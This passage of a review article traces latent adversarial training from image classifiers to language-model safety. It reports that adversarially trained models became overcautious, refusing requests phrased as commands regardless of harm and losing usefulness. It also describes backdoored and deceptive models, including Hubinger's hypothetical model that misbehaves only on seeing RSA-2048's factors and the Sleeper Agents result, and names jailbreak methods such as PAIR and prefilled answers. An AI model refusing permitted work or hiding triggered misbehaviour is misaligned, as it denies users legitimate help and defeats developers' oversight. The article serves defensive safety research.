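But it may not lower L_f itself. Suppose h(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, x₂) and g(u₁, u₂) = (u₁, 10u₂). Both constants are 10, so the limit is 100, but f multiplies each coordinate by 10, so L_f is only 10. If training reduces the 10 in g to 5, the limit falls to 50, but L_f stays at 10 because f still multiplies the first coordinate by 10.

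In real networks the limit can be extremely loose. Szegedy and colleagues had computed such limits for each of AlexNet's eight main layers, and their product is about 790,000. They pointed out that a large limit doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one rules them out.

Kumari and colleagues also estimated the constants near test images. PGD training had lowered the constant of the whole network, but they found no such pattern for the later parts. The true values are probably higher than these estimates, which relied on random noise that rarely points in the most sensitive direction. The argument is a reason to try LAT, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

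### The training procedure

LAT fine-tunes a network that has already had adversarial training. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Run PGD on the images and compute the loss on the attacked images, J_adv.
2. Set the bound for the chosen hidden layer from the shift that this attack causes there.
3. Run PGD on the activations within that bound and compute the resulting loss, J_latent.
4. Update the weights to reduce ω J_adv + (1 − ω) J_latent.

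The second step deals with the problem Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had with growing activations, because the bound now grows with the activations.

The best value of ω was 0.2, which under the formula puts four fifths of the weight on the hidden layer. But Kumari and colleagues also report that robustness rose with ω and then levelled off. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, where ω = 1 is ordinary adversarial training, which did worse. They may have swapped the two weights in one of these places.

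### Results

Kumari and colleagues compared LAT with two other ways of fine-tuning the same networks for one to five epochs (passes through the training data). One continued PGD training on the input, and the other replaced LAT's hidden perturbation with Gaussian noise. They also used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes). The table shows accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, and clean accuracy for two of the methods.

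| Dataset | PGD training, attacked | Gaussian noise, attacked | LAT, attacked | PGD training, clean | LAT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

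LAT raised adversarial accuracy by four to seven points on every dataset except MNIST, where there was little room for improvement. Gaussian noise made hardly any difference on most datasets, so the direction of the hidden perturbation mattered, as it had for word embeddings. Clean accuracy rose slightly on the two CIFAR datasets but fell on the others, by almost two points on Restricted ImageNet. On SVHN, the gain calculated from Kumari and colleagues' own figures is 5.65 points under ten-step PGD and 6.45 points under 100 steps, although they give it as 8%.

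These results are for the best hidden layer on each dataset, which favours LAT because the PGD training baseline has no layer to choose. But the choice seems to have mattered little on CIFAR-10. When Singh, Kumari and colleagues picked one of four layers at random at each training step, adversarial accuracy was 53.50%, close to the 53.84% that the best layer reached under ten-step PGD. The number of attack steps during training mattered much more. With a single step on the hidden layer, adversarial accuracy was only 48.83%.

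### Stronger attacks

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it is weak. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) therefore retested many published defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, and the fourth is a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts towards a classifier's robust accuracy only if the classifier withstands all four attacks on it.

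The table shows LAT and three other defences on CIFAR-10, with the accuracy each had originally reported under attack.

| Network | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 87.80% | 53.04% | 49.12% |
| PGD training, same architecture | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| PGD training, ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% |
| PGD training with early stopping, wider network | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |

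LAT's adversarial accuracy fell by 3.92 points, while that of the PGD-trained network with the same architecture fell by 3.00. LAT's lead over that network shrank from 6.0 points to 5.1, so most of the gain was real. By comparison, 13 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested lost more than ten points, and a few were left with almost no accuracy.

The baseline was weak, however. The ResNet-50 in the third row had ordinary adversarial training without hidden perturbations and did as well as LAT. The last row comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, in which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training can go on too long. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained network reached 56.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD shortly after they first lowered the learning rate, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Stopping at the best point gained 8.2 points,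 more than LAT did, though they picked that point using the test set. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all recent improvements on PGD training.

The networks that Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned may have declined in the same way. After more PGD training, their CIFAR-10 network scored 47.12% under ten-step PGD, close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues found at the end of training. LAT may have partly undone this overfitting. If so, it would add less to a network whose training had stopped early. The LAT network's clean accuracy was about 2.5 points higher than the early-stopped network's in the table, so the two were not equivalent.

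### One-step training

LAT takes a lot of compute because it runs PGD twice per batch, in addition to the adversarial training that comes before it. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, used hidden perturbations to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training.

Adversarial training takes the least compute when it perturbs each input with a single step along the sign of the input gradient. This method often fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear within the bound. Once the loss curves strongly, the step misses the dangerous perturbations and the network stops learning to resist them.

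Park and Lee's method, SLAT, perturbs the input and two hidden layers together. One backward pass gives the gradient g_k of the loss at each of these layers, and the perturbation there is

δ_k = η_k sign(g_k)

where η_k is the step size. The network then runs once more with all three perturbations in place and updates its weights. Every entry of δ_k pushes the loss up, so for small steps the total increase is about

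Σ_k η_k ‖g_k‖₁

where ‖g_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g_k. Training on the perturbed network therefore penalises large gradients at the hidden layers as well as at the input. Park and Lee argued that this also keeps the loss closer to linear. Their derivation relies on a rough approximation, which estimates the curvature from the gradient itself, but their measurements agreed with it. Gradients at the perturbed layers were smaller than with other methods, and the loss rose almost in a straight line along the adversarial direction.

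The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Gradient alignment is a rival method that penalises the network if its input gradient changes direction between nearby points.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 |
| One step | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 |
| One step from a random start | 90.76% | 0.44% | 100 |
| One step with gradient alignment | 82.88% | 46.22% | 298 |
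| SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 |

SLAT took about as long as ordinary one-step training and avoided that method's collapse, but its adversarial accuracy was four points lower than PGD's. SLAT also scored lower than PGD on CIFAR-100 (23.02% against 26.00%) and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (16.38% against 18.78%).

SLAT perturbs two fairly early hidden layers. When Park and Lee moved the perturbations to two later ones, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to zero. Perturbing all four gave 43.58% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.41%. Szegedy and colleagues and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had seen the opposite, though they were measuring clean accuracy. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applies LAT to both ImageNet classifiers and language models. After trying different layers, the researchers settled on the first one after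 the convolutions for images and a fairly early one for language models.

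## Latent adversarial training for language model safety: what changed

### The same objective

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues returned to hidden-layer perturbations with a new purpose but almost the same mathematics. With h and g again standing for the parts of the network before and after the perturbed layer, training solves

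min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

and PGD finds δ. The perturbation is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the model away from the right output without aiming at any particular wrong one. Casper and colleagues cite the earlier work on images, including Kumari and colleagues' paper. They also describe word embeddings as a language model's first latent state, and use adversarial training on embeddings, as in FreeLB, as a baseline.

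Unlike Kumari and colleagues, Casper and colleagues perturbed only the activations, and they tried a range of bounds instead of deriving one from an attack on the input. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, so that the attack wouldn't push them to irrelevant values. They say it is still hard to choose the bound in a principled way.

### Inputs nobody has found

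Ordinary adversarial training works only against failures that developers can get the model to produce. This is hard with backdoors, also called trojans. Someone poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a certain keyword. The model behaves normally without the trigger, and developers have little chance of guessing it.

Casper and colleagues argue that an adversary with access to the hidden layers may not need the trigger. The trigger can only work by changing the model's activations, so perturbing those activations might cause the same misbehaviour, which training could then suppress. They expected finding such a perturbation to be easier than searching through inputs, because hidden layers represent the input more compactly and abstractly.

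Many perturbed activations correspond to no real input. This was a drawback in Kumari and colleagues' tests, but Casper and colleagues consider it an advantage, because training against a wider range of activations than real inputs can produce may cover failures that developers have missed.

Researchers who use latent adversarial training for language model safety don't assume that an attacker can reach the perturbed layer, and neither did Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow in their 2016 paper. Unlike Miyato and his colleagues, the safety researchers use the perturbations to train a defence, which they test on inputs that the model didn't see in training.

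This reasoning also arose separately in writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, developed a proposal by Paul Christiano. They were concerned that a model could behave well throughout training but unacceptably on some input after its release. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to factor the number to expose the behaviour in training. Someone might publish the factors years later, and the model would then misbehave when it saw them.

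Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by asking it only to describe such an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors", instead of producing one. Hubinger calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs. If the model would behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, the adversary should be able to find such a pseudo-input easily. It should also be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them. This second condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", on which no model could behave acceptably.

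A hidden-layer perturbation can serve as a pseudo-input. If certain activations indicate that the factors that trigger bad behaviour are present, the adversary can change those activations without knowing what the factors are. The bound on the perturbation must be large enough to bring out the bad behaviour, but small enough that a good model can withstand the perturbation. Casper and colleagues thank Christiano and Hubinger for their posts on the idea.

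### Tests on backdoors and unseen attacks

Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to implant backdoors. They then fine-tuned it on data without the triggers, using LAT, random perturbations of the same layer, or adversarial training on the input (for text, on the embeddings). They measured performance on clean data, on kinds of attack not used in training, and on inputs containing the triggers. They repeated this with different bounds on the perturbations and plotted clean performance against robustness. A larger area under the curve of best trade-offs means a better method.

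The image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch and four by a natural feature that some pictures already contained. LAT improved the area by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did, both for 18 unseen attacks and for the patch backdoors. For the natural-feature backdoors, the difference was only 1.5%. Training on pixels was a weak baseline for the unseen attacks because it had left most versions of the network more vulnerable to them than before.

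The text classification experiments used a model that detects descriptions of people being injured. LAT outperformed embedding perturbations by 1.1% on adversarial passages written by people and by 1.0% on backdoors. This comparison is a better test of whether perturbing deeper layers helps, because both methods perturb internal representations. Moving the perturbations from the embeddings to the third of 24 hidden layers improved the results very little.

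The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues implanted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat that made it produce nonsense after certain keywords, then tried to remove them by fine-tuning on desirable text. On the same backdoors, LAT did better than embedding perturbations with one dataset and worse with another. Under some settings, LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations all strengthened a backdoor. The study did not test jailbreaks.

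### Targeted perturbations

An untargeted perturbation can stop a model from refusing a harmful request without causing a harmful answer, for example by making the model produce gibberish. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead used targeted perturbations, which push the model towards a particular harmful answer.

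Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer r and a harmless answer c, such as a refusal. The attack chooses δ to minimise

−log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. Training then keeps δ in place and adjusts the weights to minimise the same expression with the answers swapped:

−log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ))

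Another loss, computed on harmless requests without perturbations, helps preserve the model's normal behaviour. For Llama-3-8B, this loss penalised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the newly trained model.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread through the network, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each layer. They perturbed activations only at the request's token positions, not the answer's.

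The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same kind of loss without perturbations. PAIR is an automated jailbreak method in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The first four rows give the proportion of attacks that succeeded. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
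|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| Optimised text added to the request | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Optimised text and many examples in the prompt | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Perturbations reduced the success of every attack but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The model in the last column was trained with perturbations to both its embeddings and its hidden layers, so the table doesn't show how much the hidden-layer perturbations contributed. On Llama-2-7B, refusal training with embedding perturbations alone cut PAIR's success from 0.177 to 0.030. Adding hidden-layer perturbations gave the best average result across the attacks.

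The success rates also depend heavily on the judge. With a different automated judge, PAIR succeeded against the original Llama-3 model 54% of the time rather than 8.9%, though the comparison between methods was much the same. Sheshadri and colleagues also found ways to jailbreak their trained model by hand.

They tried untargeted perturbations in the same setting. These reduced general ability less and gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most attacks, but much weaker protection against optimised text and attacks that write the start of the answer.

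Targeted LAT was also good at removing backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models in which other researchers had planted triggers for harmful answers. They fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, and used a separate model to score the answers for safety. For one backdoor, the safety score with the trigger present was −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Adding LAT worked much better than DPO alone on all five models, without knowledge of the triggers, and generally lowered MMLU scores by less than a point.

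Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that LAT solves the "Sleeper Agent" problem. In that experiment, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, adversarial training sometimes strengthened a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the models from that experiment, and they knew roughly what the backdoors they were trying to remove did, which let them use other harmful text as the target. Developers who don't know what a backdoor does can't choose a target so easily, and untargeted LAT has a much weaker record on language models.

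They also used LAT to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. Retraining a model repeatedly on two examples restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. Much of the knowledge was therefore still easy to recover after LAT.

### Embedding perturbations for safety

The older technique of perturbing embeddings entered safety training at about the same time. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier work on the technique, including FreeLB, had mostly aimed to improve generalisation. They wanted to know whether the technique could also protect against jailbreaks written in ordinary text.

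The CAT method uses targeted perturbations of the embeddings. It trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and adds ordinary training on useful conversations. Its main advantage is speed, since it needs 20 passes through the model for each example, compared with about 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier defence that searches for adversarial text during training.

In a test with 40 harmful requests, the PAIR attack succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT and 40% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2. It succeeded often against two other models trained with CAT. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a variant of CAT but left out the perturbations, the model became no more robust.

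The limit on perturbation size may partly explain why CAT protected models better than earlier training on embeddings had. FreeLB limits the perturbation over the whole text, while CAT limits it separately for each word piece, so the total perturbation over 100 word pieces can be ten times as long as the limit for one. Unlike FreeLB, CAT also trains against a specific kind of failure.

It is not obvious why training on embeddings that match no text should protect against text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that receives N worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with a bound of ε on the embeddings, the model's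 expected error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest. They measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers this limit, even though the attack is on the input, not the embeddings. The formula also reflects the scaling problem that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow solved by normalising the embeddings, because larger embeddings mean larger singular values.

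Like Kumari and colleagues' Lipschitz argument, the proof concerns only an upper limit. It also covers linear regression, which is very different from refusing harmful requests.

### How the defences have held up

Fu and Wang also tested CAT on six language models, with slightly different training settings. The table shows PAIR's success rate and the tested model's usefulness, measured by how often a language model judge preferred the tested model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after adjusting for length.

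| Model | PAIR, original | PAIR, CAT | Usefulness, original | Usefulness, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.4% | 7.8% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 12.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.2% | 13.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% | 5.0% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2% | 15.2% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.0% | 4.4% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

CAT made every model harder to jailbreak but less useful, and Mistral-7B lost most of its usefulness. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss this damage. Xhonneux and colleagues had already warned that a model can do well on them while refusing most requests in conversation. They noticed that adversarially trained models, including their own, tended to refuse requests phrased as commands and accept the same requests phrased politely, whether or not the requests were harmful. The harmful requests in the training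 data were mostly commands.

Fu and Wang tried to improve the trade-off by penalising differences between the singular values. Usefulness rose from 36.7% to 65.1% on Vicuna-7B but fell from 45.7% to 29.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment is weak evidence for the theory because they also cut the weight of the adversarial loss to a fifth, which could by itself have made some models more useful and easier to attack.

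Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a harmful request into the past tense or translates it. They argue that the training examples cover too few of the ways people phrase requests. They used another language model to generate more varied examples, applied embedding perturbations to those, and found that this made models substantially more robust. Two of the researchers, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn, had helped develop CAT.

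*MixAT* (2025) likewise found that training on embedding perturbations alone generalises poorly, and made models more robust by also training on attacks made of real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the embedding perturbations unchanged but gives more weight to the hardest examples. These newer methods all build on CAT's embedding perturbations, so they don't show how much perturbing deeper layers would add.

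Latent adversarial training (LAT) is now a useful part of defending against jailbreaks, but far from a complete defence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes LAT as a more general method than ordinary adversarial training, but warns that adversarial training alone is "not a silver bullet". It notes that robustness remains largely unsolved for image classifiers after a decade of work. Defences for text are hard even to test, because a failed search for a jailbreak may only mean that the search was too weak.

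The effect of model size is also uncertain. Casper, Sheshadri, Xhonneux, Fu and their colleagues all used language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *MixAT* reports that its method also works on larger models, but none of these studies shows how well hidden-layer perturbations would protect the most capable models.

### The earlier methods and LAT compared

The table sets the three earlier methods beside the untargeted and targeted versions of LAT for safety.

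| | Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) | FreeLB (2019) | Kumari and colleagues (2019) | Casper and colleagues (2024) | Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better text classification | Better fine-tuning | More robust image classifiers | Protection against unforeseen failures | Removal of known kinds of harmful behaviour |
| Place of perturbation | Word embeddings | Word embeddings | One hidden layer, plus the input | One hidden layer | Usually four hidden layers, plus embeddings for jailbreaks |
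| Targeted? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Data needed | Labelled text, and optionally unlabelled text | Labelled examples of the task | Labelled images | Ordinary task data, with no examples of the failure | Examples of harmful behaviour, plus harmless data |
| Assumed threat | None | None for the main aim | Small changes to pixels | Backdoors and unknown attacks | Jailbreaks, backdoors and recovery of unlearned knowledge |
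| Measure of success | Error on ordinary text | Scores on language tasks | Accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy | Trade-off between clean performance and robustness to unseen attacks and backdoors | Attack success, safety with the trigger present, knowledge recovered, and general ability |
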